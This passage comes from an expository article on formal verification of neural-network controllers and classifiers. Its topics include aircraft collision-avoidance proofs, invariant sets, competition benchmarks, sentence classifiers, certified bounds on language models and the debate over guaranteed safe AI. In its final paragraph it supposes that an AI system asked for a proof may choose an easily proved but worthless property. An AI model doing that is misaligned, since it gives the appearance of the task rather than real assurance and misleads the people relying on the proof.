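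Another source of error is the choice between advisories. With five possible advisories per second, the number of boxes could reach 5^20, or about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues repeatedly merge the two closest boxes with the same advisory until at most five remain, one per advisory. Each merged box also contains the space between the originals, which the aircraft may never enter. If a box covers parts of both the "strong left" and "strong right" regions, the method has to allow for left, then right, then left again, even when no single encounter would produce that sequence.

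Smaller starting boxes reduce all of these errors but multiply the computation needed. Many tools also use shapes that follow rotations better than boxes do, such as star sets and Taylor models (a polynomial plus an error interval).

### Following the aircraft forward

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the space of encounters into fixed cells, used ReluVal to find the possible advisories in each, and traced which cells the aircraft can reach from one second to the next. For VerticalCAS, their system of climb and descent advisories, this required 653,600 cells, 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of processor time. They assumed the intruder flies level.

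The result depends on how closely the pilot follows the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer set an expected acceleration for each advisory and let the actual acceleration differ from it by up to δ.

| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost (ft) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 215 |
| 4 | 113 |
| 5 | 101 |
| 6 | 12, so no proof |

The 12-foot bound at δ = 6 may result from the over-approximation, so it does not show that a near mid-air collision can happen. For δ = 0, the set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. The system stays within those cells from then on, so the guarantee has no time limit.

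The proof failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds. If the intruder is slightly above the ownship, the network advises a descent. But a pilot who is still following an earlier advisory to climb takes the ownship above the intruder. The network may then switch to "climb", and the pilot again responds too late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by adding a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

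Analyzing HorizontalCAS, their system for turns, took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. They proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet, but only if both aircraft follow their assumed turn rates almost exactly. After they retrained the networks to alert more readily, the proof held with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but alerts became more frequent. With a position error of up to 5% of the distance, the proof failed because in many cells the networks could advise a strong turn in either direction, whatever the previous advisory had been.

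Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks the aircraft only at separate instants. Their own analysis also covers the time between those instants, and it uses the five original ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder enters an 8,000-foot circle around the ownship at 600 feet per second and never turns, while the ownship flies at 700 feet per second. They divided the possible positions and headings at entry into 198,764 boxes and split any box they could not prove safe into smaller ones, up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was only around 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. The other 9.7% of starting states are undecided, because a failed proof can result from either a real collision or an error in the method's bounds.

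*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) analyzes ten encounters instead of a whole range, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. Most start with the aircraft more than 40,000 feet apart. The tools NNV and nnenum both showed that all ten were safe. NNV allowed the ownship's starting position to vary by 100 feet in each direction, except in one tail chase, where varying both coordinates made it run out of memory. nnenum allowed 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. Speeds and initial headings were fixed, and the networks ran every two seconds instead of every second.

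### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, start their analysis from the possible collisions. Only relative positions matter, so they put the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and divide all ownship states within 500 feet of it into small sets.

For each set and each advisory that might have been in force, the search computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact when speed and turn rate are constant. The search then runs the networks on those earlier states. If the networks would have given a different advisory in all of them, the aircraft cannot have followed that path, and the search drops the branch. Otherwise it goes back another second. A branch that goes back to when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, describes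 a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

To avoid reasoning about ReLUs, Bak and Tran round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. Each set then contains only finitely many network inputs, so the program can run the network on all of them. If no branch gets back to the start, the system with rounding is safe, though this does not quite prove that the original is. If a branch does, they make the grid finer and try again. They eventually found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, lets the aircraft collide. They also report that stricter limits on the ownship's speed make the rounded system provably safe.

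The model assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight. These favorable assumptions would weaken a safety proof, but they strengthen this result because the networks fail even under them. Checking for collisions only once a second also favors the networks. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone between checks, so the search could miss a collision, but the ones it finds are real within the model.

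The three studies of the original networks do not contradict each other, because they covered different cases. Clavière and colleagues used one pair of speeds and left almost a tenth of the starting states undecided. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked the regions around ten encounters. Bak and Tran searched all speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

### Sets that the system never leaves

The braking rule keeps the car safe for an unlimited time, yet we can check it without following the car for more than one control period. Let d be the gap, v the speed and T the control period, and suppose the network can only brake or coast. Let S be the set of states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance:

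d ≥ v²/10.

If the car is in S and brakes for one period, then

v′ = v − 5T and d′ = d − vT + 2.5T².

Expanding v′²/10 gives v²/10 − vT + 2.5T². The gap and the stopping distance have shrunk by the same amount, so the car is still in S. If it stops before the period ends, it has travelled v²/10, which is at most d. If the car coasts instead, v stays the same and the gap becomes d − vT, so the car is still in S only if d ≥ v²/10 + vT.

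A car that starts in S therefore stays there as long as the network satisfies one condition:

if v²/10 ≤ d ≤ v²/10 + vT, the output is "brake".

This is an output constraint whose permitted outputs depend on the input, and a verifier needs to check it only once. The constraint covers a single run of the network, but the argument about S applies again after every period, so the car never hits the obstacle. Control engineers call a set like S an invariant set.

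In the head-on encounter used for the mixing test, any output constraint that guaranteed safety had to reject one of two safe controllers. Constraints based on invariant sets also reject some safe controllers. Suppose an invariant set contains every state from which some sequence of turns still avoids a collision. If the ownship has begun a left turn at the last possible moment, turning right is no longer safe, so the constraint forbids it. A controller that always turns right violates the constraint in that state, even though it would never get there because it never turns left. A network can therefore be safe from every realistic starting point and still fail the query.

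A barrier certificate uses a function B to describe an invariant set. B is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every collision. If B is at most zero in one state, it is still at most zero one period later. For the car, B(d, v) = v²/10 − d works. In harder problems, researchers often train a second network to compute B. The verifier then receives one large network that contains the controller, one step of the plant and B, and searches for a state x where B(x) ≤ 0 but B(x′) > 0, where x′ is the state one period after x.

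A Lyapunov function shows that a system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. The cart on the one-metre track is a distance y = |x1 − x2| from its charging station. If the controller at least halves y every second, y is a Lyapunov function, and after ten seconds the cart is within 1/1024 m, or about a millimetre, of the station. The verifier only has to search for a state from which more than half the distance remains after one second.

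The yearly verification competition includes both kinds of certificate. The cersyve benchmark covers barrier-type certificates, and LSNC, the drone benchmark, covers Lyapunov functions. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck fully solved LSNC in 2026, so a verifier that does well on classifiers may be of little use for certificates.

### Invariant sets for aircraft

The boundary of S is curved because its equation contains v², and most verifiers accept only straight boundaries. For speeds between 19 and 20 m/s and T = 0.1, one could require braking over the whole box 36.1 ≤ d ≤ 42. But this is too strict, because the original rule lets the car coast at 19 m/s with a gap of 41 m. Using narrower speed ranges reduces the problem.

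*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does the same for an early version of VerticalCAS. It calls an advisory "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one control period and still avoid a collision by then switching to the strongest climb or descent. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a state with a safeable advisory stays safe. A counterexample is a state where a safeable advisory exists but the network gives one that is not safeable.

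The aircraft follow parabolas when they accelerate, so Julian and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries with straight lines, which always enlarged the unsafe side, and cut the regions into thin slices. This gave 42,032 Reluplex queries, which took 11 hours. The networks failed about 9% of them, most often by giving "clear of conflict", and the failures were densest about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Some of the failures may lie in the strips that the straight lines added, where the advisory is still safe.

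Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this approach into a general method, VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted decisions in every state. For the car, the envelope always permits braking and permits coasting only when the gap is large enough. Someone first proves, without any network, that every controller within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can express both the steps of a program and the differential equations of a plant, and a computer checks it. The query for the network is then

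x is in the invariant set, and f(x) is not a decision that the envelope permits at x.

If a verifier proves this formula unsatisfiable, the safety proof also applies to the network. Control theorists have already worked out envelopes for many systems, and VerSAILLE can reuse them.

To handle the curved conditions, Teuber and colleagues built a second program, Mosaic, which replaces them with linear approximations and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. Any counterexample lies in a region where the network is linear, so Mosaic can check the original curved condition exactly there. For the aircraft problem, Mosaic needs about 19,000 queries, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could produce up to 39 trillion.

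Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", with an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 |
| Descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min (two networks) | Unsafe | 5.2 to 5.5 |
| The four strengthened climbs and descents | Unsafe | 3.7 to 4.9 |

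In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a strong descent, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close. For the unsafe networks, Mosaic listed every violating region, between about 5,000 and 49,000 per network. A developer could use these regions for retraining.

The "safe" verdicts in this table are limited because the analysis ignores every case in which the network outputs "clear of conflict", the advisory for which Julian and colleagues had found the most failures. The unsafe verdicts are compatible with the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, who used smaller networks (five hidden layers of 25 units instead of six of 45) and a narrower range of pilot responses. The claim that VerticalCAS is safe is therefore meaningful only for specified networks.

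In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It did very well in tests, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### VerticalCAS and cruise control in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers.

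In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. For each of the next ten seconds, the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet, whichever of several permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools checked only cases in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer, rather than every combination of choices.

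| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | Holds | Fails |
| 25.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |
| 28.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results, and JuliaReach, which covered only the middle acceleration, agrees on its four. No run took more than 0.4 seconds. In the second row, the same network passes or fails depending on how the pilot carries out its advice. The first row does not prove safety for every pilot either, because a choice that brings the aircraft closer now may trigger a stronger advisory a second later, so it need not be the worst choice in the long run.

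In the last two rows, the network fails a specification that no controller could have met. The strongest climb in the benchmark accelerates the ownship at 10.7 ft/s², a third of gravity. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and is descending at 25.5 ft/s, it will be only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, even if it begins this climb at once. At 28.5 ft/s, the separation is smaller still. A failure would not be a near mid-air collision, however, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the test ends.

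Sasaki and colleagues also give the advisories as climbs and descents of 1,500 and 2,500 ft/s. That must be a mistake for feet per minute, which Julian and Kochenderfer use, as do Julian and colleagues. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/s would exceed the speed of sound, while 1,500 ft/min is 25 ft/s. In a program that copied the mistake, the simulated pilot would never reach the required rate and would keep accelerating.

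In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 79 to 100 m when the car in front starts to slow down. The gap has to stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 m at the initial speed. All four tools proved this in about three seconds or less. But the specification covers only the first five seconds of driving, while the front car is still slowing down. Teuber and colleagues argue that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip, so they prefer invariant sets.

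One of the tools, immrax, models the network as if it reacted continuously instead of once per control period. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller keeps the pendulum within its limits when the network runs every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found that the same network violates those limits when it reacts continuously. A proof for one control period therefore doesn't guarantee safety for another, even a shorter one.

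Long sequences of short periods are also hard to analyse. In the CartPole benchmark, the network runs 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Only CORA proved the property, and only after shrinking the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. The networks in ARCH-COMP have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

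### Avoiding, reaching, and doing both

Collision avoidance only requires the system to stay out of a set of unsafe states. Other controllers must also reach a target set. Three ARCH-COMP benchmarks include examples of both kinds of requirement.

| Benchmark | Requirement |
|---|---|
| TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm | With one controller, all four state variables stay between −2 and 2 for 20 s. With two others, the cart's position and speed reach a small target set within 5 s. |
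| Unicycle, a simple model of a car | Position, heading and speed reach a small target set within 10 s, despite small disturbances. |
| Navigation, a robot on a plane | The robot never touches an obstacle and is in the goal region after 6 s. |

To prove that a system avoids a set, a tool shows that the computed reachable sets never intersect it. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tool usually shows that the whole reachable set lies inside the goal at a single moment. This is stricter than the requirement, because different starting states could reach the goal at different times. The unicycle reaches its target only at the end of the ten seconds, so JuliaReach had to split the starting states into 21 boxes and evaluate the reachable sets exactly at t = 10.

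In the navigation benchmark, the robot starts at rest near (3, 3), the goal surrounds (0, 0), and a square obstacle lies between them. Neither requirement is enough alone, because a controller that never moves the robot avoids the obstacle without reaching the goal, while one that drives straight to the goal goes through the obstacle.

The benchmark also compares two ways of training. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could prove it only for the second network.

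### What the proofs take for granted

A closed-loop proof replaces assumptions about the right advisory with assumptions about the world, which can be false. The car that starts to brake 42 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can then crash even though the network satisfies its constraint. If the road is wet and the car decelerates at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. If the sensor reports 42 m when the gap is really 39 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. If the obstacle is another vehicle rolling towards the car at 5 m/s, it covers 20 m in the four seconds the car needs to stop, so they collide.

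The studies of turn advisories make similar assumptions about aircraft:

| Study | Speeds of ownship and intruder (ft/s) | Intruder | Ownship's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 200 and 185 | Flies almost straight | Nearly exact | Safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 700 and 600 | Flies straight | Exact | Safe for 90.3% of starting states |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Fixed for each encounter | Follows a fixed path | Exact | Safe in ten encounters |
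| Bak and Tran | 100–1200 and 0–1200 | Flies straight | Exact | Collisions found |

None of the four lets the intruder manoeuvre freely. Some limit on the intruder is unavoidable, since no controller can escape a pursuer that is just as fast and agile. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer prove safety when they set both speeds equal. But a real intruder may well turn, and if it has its own collision-avoidance system, it will turn in the same encounters as the ownship. Clavière and colleagues leave the case where both aircraft have such systems to future work.

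A proof also has to rule out a collision for every pilot response it permits, however improbable, while the system's design only has to make a collision unlikely. When Julian and Kochenderfer generated the VerticalCAS table, they let a pilot without an active advisory accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, but they reduced this limit to 3 ft/s² for the basic proof. That proof doesn't cover stronger responses, and someone still has to estimate how often they occur. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the assumptions behind a proof would have to be about that reliable too.

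## Can such constraints be stated for images and language?

A collision-avoidance network receives distances, angles and speeds, so a reader can tell from the bounds of an input region which encounters it covers. A pedestrian detector receives images, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. No set of lower and upper bounds on those values describes "all images that contain a pedestrian".

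A camera with a single row of four pixels is enough to see why. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and put a dark object in front of a white wall at position p, anywhere from 0 to 3. Pixel i, counting from zero, then has the brightness

min(1, |p − i|).

The image is (1, 0, 1, 1) at p = 1 and (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) at p = 1.5. A detector adds up how far each pixel falls short of white and reports an object if the total is at least 0.5. The total is 1 at every position, so the detector never misses this object.

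As the object moves from one end to the other, each pixel takes every value between 0 and 1. The smallest box that contains all the images therefore lets every pixel range from 0 to 1, and it also contains the blank wall, (1, 1, 1, 1). Requiring the detector to report an object throughout this box would require a false alarm on the blank wall. Similarly, a box that contains a photograph of a dark coat on a light pavement and one of a light coat at night also contains pictures of empty streets.

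### Regions for images

The most common substitute is local robustness, where the input region is a small box around one labelled photograph. In the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, each pixel may change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A proof shows that noise within that limit can't change the label. It doesn't cover another photograph of the same person. In the digit experiments by Geng and colleagues, such boxes contained none of the test images.

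The output constraint can also be hard to choose for photographs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an object detector that proposes five bounding boxes in each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy the property while also reporting objects that are not there.

A second approach describes the image by a few meaningful quantities and uses a program to draw it. In the four-pixel example, the brightness formula is such a program. ReLUs can compute it, so we can add it to the front of the detector as extra layers. The combined network has one input, p, and the property "the detector reports an object for 0 ≤ p ≤ 3" is an ordinary query with a true answer. Nobody has such a formula for street scenes, so researchers train a generative network to draw the images.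 The input region then lies in the generator's latent space, the space of number lists that the generator turns into images.

Several competition benchmarks work this way, including LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark described earlier. The table gives the best results by any tool in 2026 on two others, cGAN and distribution shift. It also includes MetaRoom, which instead derives its bounds from camera movement.

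| Benchmark | What varies | Required output | Holds | Fails | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle, four noise values | An estimate close to that distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | How a handwritten digit is slanted | The right digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Position or angle of a robot's camera | The right object out of 20 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The cGAN benchmark takes its name from the conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator receives a distance and some noise, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. The discriminator judges whether an image is real and estimates the distance. In each query, the requested distance and the noise can vary within small ranges, and the estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range centred on the same distance.

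A proof shows that the two networks agree. If the generator draws a vehicle at 20 metres when asked for 10, and the discriminator has learned the same mistake, the property can still hold. A violation could come from an error in either network. The queries also ignore the discriminator's real-or-fake output, so the region may include images that the discriminator would classify as fake.

Each query in the distribution-shift benchmark starts from an image of one real digit. The network joins a generator to a classifier and has 792 inputs. The image's pixels fix 784 of them, and the other eight control how the image changes. The input region is a ball around the typical slant for that digit. Six tools settled all 72 queries, so putting a generator in front of a classifier does not necessarily make a query too hard to settle. Each proof covers one digit and the slants that the generator can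 produce.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. In the four-pixel example, the object was always black. A pale object at p = 1 might give (1, 0.6, 1, 1), a total of 0.4, and the detector would miss it even though the property over p has been proved. Someone has to show separately that the generator can produce every image the camera might capture, which is close to the original problem of describing those images.

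MetaRoom uses geometry instead of a trained generator. It scans rooms as dense point clouds and computes what a camera would see as it moves along one axis or turns about another. The resulting input region has a physical meaning, but it covers only the rooms as scanned, so the proof no longer applies if somebody moves a chair or dims the lights.

For the competition, the makers then simplified each set of views to a lower and an upper bound on each pixel. The camera has one degree of freedom, but the resulting box has 5,376 dimensions and can contain images that no camera position produces. With the four-pixel camera, suppose the object appears to move from p = 1 to p = 1 + s, where s is at most 1. Pixel 1 brightens from 0 to s while pixel 2 darkens from 1 to 1 − s. The box of these ranges also contains (1, s, 1, 1), in which pixel 1 has brightened but pixel 2 has not yet darkened. Its total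 is 1 − s, so the property holds over the box only if s is at most 0.5, even though the detector is right at every position. This is one reason to keep the movements tiny. Some of MetaRoom's six violations may also be images that no camera position produces.

### Sentences as boxes

Text poses a further difficulty, because a program must first turn each sentence into a list of numbers. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used to handle this in the safeNLP benchmark, the competition's set of sentence classifiers.

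They chose two tasks in which a wrong answer matters. In one, a chatbot has to recognise when a user is asking whether it is a machine, since some laws require it to disclose this. The data are 6,800 questions, such as "Are you a robot?" and others that only resemble it. In the other task, the chatbot has to recognise medical questions so that it can avoid answering them. A query for either task takes five steps to build and check:

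1. Take a sentence from the positive class, for example a question about whether the chatbot is a machine.
2. Generate variants. Simple rules add typing errors and drop or repeat words, and a language model, Vicuna, rephrases the whole sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a vector of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
4. Draw the smallest box around these vectors.
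5. Ask a verifier whether a small classifier, with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, answers "positive" at every point in the box.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both found that 418 of the 1,080 properties hold and 662 fail. Each failure means that the classifier misjudges at least one point in the box, but not necessarily a sentence that someone could write. Most points in the box match no sentence, because the box is continuous and sentences map to separate points. Sentence-BERT can't turn a counterexample back into text, so nobody can see what it would mean.

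The small network from the first section, y = |x1 − x2|, can stand in for the classifier. Suppose three variants of a question have the vectors (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the answer is "positive" when y is at most 0.8. All three give y = 0. But the smallest box around them is the whole unit square, which includes (1, 0), where y = 1. The verifier correctly reports a violation even though all three variants get the right answer. A narrow box rotated to lie along the diagonal would avoid this violation, and Casadio and colleagues introduce rotated boxes for that reason.

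The more serious error for safety is leaving out valid phrasings. The box holds every variant that someone generated, but people can phrase a question in countless other ways, and some of these will have vectors outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Casadio and colleagues call a region generalisable if it contains new sentences of the same kind. They find that larger balls around single sentences contain more new sentences but are harder to verify. Boxes drawn around variants did better than balls on both counts.

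A sentence with a different meaning can also fall inside the box. One of the original questions says the user likes chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the vector for this new sentence is in the box, the property requires the classifier to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring such errors and reporting them with the share of boxes verified.

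The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a classifier flags harmless questions, because it has no queries about negative sentences. Every query requires the answer "positive", so a classifier that always gives this answer would satisfy all 1,080, compared with 418 for the trained one, but would be useless as a filter.

Even with a perfect score, the proof would cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT or whatever writes the chatbot's reply after the filter has recognised the question.

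### Proofs about language models

Researchers have begun to verify language models themselves. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Given a text, GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) on how likely it is to come next. The property is that the highest-scoring token remains the same when the vectors that represent the text change slightly. The method compares this token directly with the 20 tokens closest to it in score and, for the rest, uses a limit on how fast their scores can change. That limit depends on a constant estimated from samples and then doubled as a precaution. If the doubled value is still too low, the certificate may be wrong, so this guarantee is weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu.

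In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use regions that are closer to language. For each word in a sentence, they take the vectors of its synonyms and all the points between them. The region combines these sets, so it contains every sentence that can be made by replacing words with their synonyms. With five choices for each of ten words, that is nearly ten million sentences.

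People often study a language model through a simpler network that imitates one of its layers and whose active units they can label. Ladner and Althoff prove upper limits on the difference between the layer and its imitation. Current verifiers cannot propagate the whole input region through GPT-2, so at each layer Ladner and Althoff use a set built from the values that sample paraphrases produce there. Other paraphrases may produce values outside this set. To join the layers into one proof, each layer's output set has to fit inside the next layer's input set, but at the one layer for which the paper gives a figure, the input set is about five times too small.

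They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, a paper on formal certificates of fairness, that synonyms can alter a model's predictions. Where this happens, the property "synonyms don't change the prediction" is false, so even a better verifier could not prove it. It may also be the wrong property to require, because a different word can make a different continuation more natural.

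*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual proof methods still apply only to small networks, though it predicts that they will extend to some properties of models with billions of parameters. It adds that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of tokens and of changes that preserve meaning. NeuralSAT's developers have started work on GPT models under the name ZonoGPT.

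### Bounds on a probability

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The softmax function makes all of these positive, so every possible response has some chance of appearing. If even one of them is unacceptable, no such model can meet the requirement that it never gives an unacceptable response. It is more useful to ask how likely such responses are.

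*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability for one prompt at a time. The user supplies a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a finished response. BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses, always continuing with the most likely unfinished one. If the checker has accepted responses with a total probability of 0.54 and rejected others with a total of 0.24, the remaining 0.22 is unexplored. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.54 and 0.76. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

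They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in the competition. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was provably below 90%, and safe if it was provably at least 90%. One test used 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For Llama-3.3-70B, 279 prompts were risky and one was safe, while for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, 54 were risky and 142 were safe. The remaining prompts were not proved to be either. Each prompt took about two minutes. Sampling responses at random with the same budget proved only 34 prompts risky for the Llama model, partly because a repeated response adds no information.

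BEAVER can handle such large models because it covers a single input with a vast number of possible outputs, and it only needs to run the model forwards. An output-constraint property instead covers infinitely many inputs, each with one output. The responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, and longer ones make the tree grow rapidly. The bounds also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities, so a chatbot that sharpens or truncates them needs a new analysis.

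Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a stated collection to support claims about the whole collection. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts are risky for each of the five models. This guarantee is statistical and applies only to that collection, which may differ from what real users or attackers write.

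Other certificates are statistical. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent answer. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, deterministic proofs cover text networks with up to about a million parameters, while smoothing covers networks with up to about a billion. But smoothing's guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) estimates certificates for individual examples from the average effect of random changes, but it could certify unmodified models only on certain tasks and to a limited extent.

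In all this work, someone also has to choose what counts as acceptable. For email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues' checker looks for any of 3,294 known addresses, which is a precise test. For toxicity, it rejects any response that Detoxify, another neural network, scores at 0.5 or more. An insult that Detoxify scores below 0.5 counts as acceptable, and the bound is still correct. Wadhwa and colleagues write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to rely on some checker.

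### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

The main question in a wider dispute is also whether people can write the needed specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

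The closed-loop proofs for aircraft already have this form. The equations of motion are the world model, the minimum separation is the specification, and a program such as ReluVal is the verifier. People disagree about whether the approach can extend to systems that write software, give advice or run a company.

Critics doubt the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof applies to a mathematical description and can guarantee at most an approximation of what happens in the physical world. The aircraft proofs support this concern, since one of them no longer held when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds. A conversational assistant would need a world model that includes how people react to it. "Causes no harm" would also need a definition, and even a word like "toxic" is currently defined by another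 network's score.

Some researchers who build proofs for language systems accept this limit. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proves that an output meets a stated specification, for example that a particular measure of how well a legal brief's claims are covered equals 82.3%. The inputs to that calculation come from machine learning and may be wrong. The paper doesn't attempt to prove that the brief is sound, which would require a formalisation of the world.

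One reply is that a world model can give ranges instead of exact values, as Julian and Kochenderfer's did when they let the pilot's acceleration vary. But their proof failed when they widened the range far enough. For human behaviour, any range wide enough to be trustworthy may be too wide for a proof to succeed.

Another reply is that the proof can cover what the advanced system produces instead of the system itself. An unverified AI could design a flight controller, and a verifier could check the controller before anyone uses it. Only the controller would then need a specification, and its task is narrow enough to have one. This is the most convincing version of the programme, but it protects people only if they use the advanced system solely to produce things that can be checked. It offers little for a general assistant whose output is conversation.

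Testing has the same weakness. Wadhwa and colleagues note that benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, use the same checkers as their proofs. If a checker is unreliable, both are. A proof at least makes the definition of bad behaviour explicit. However, a tester who reads a strange response can notice a problem that no one had defined, while a verifier checks only for violations of the formula it is given.

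### What cheaper proofs would change

AI has made verifiers and proofs easier to produce. A coding agent did most of the work on the verifier that came second in 2026, and Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to write their mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* also uses Lean, to check that stated conditions hold before and after each action of an AI agent.

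Faster proofs do not make a false property true. With a better prover, the 662 failed properties in safeNLP would still be false, and the blank wall would still contain no object. The prover could at most find the safeNLP violations sooner.

They could help people write better specifications, though. Someone drafting a property could ask for a proof that the region isn't empty, that a constant network would fail, or that the property follows from a rule they already trust. If one of these proofs is impossible, the draft needs work. Such checks would have exposed several faults described earlier, including mixed-up units and queries that a classifier can satisfy by always answering "positive". Few people run these checks now because each one takes effort.

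An AI system asked to deliver a proved property may choose one that is easy to prove but worth little. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement, so a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one. For a collision-avoidance rule, that means reading a few inequalities. For "the response is not toxic", the statement includes all the weights of Detoxify, which nobody can judge by reading.
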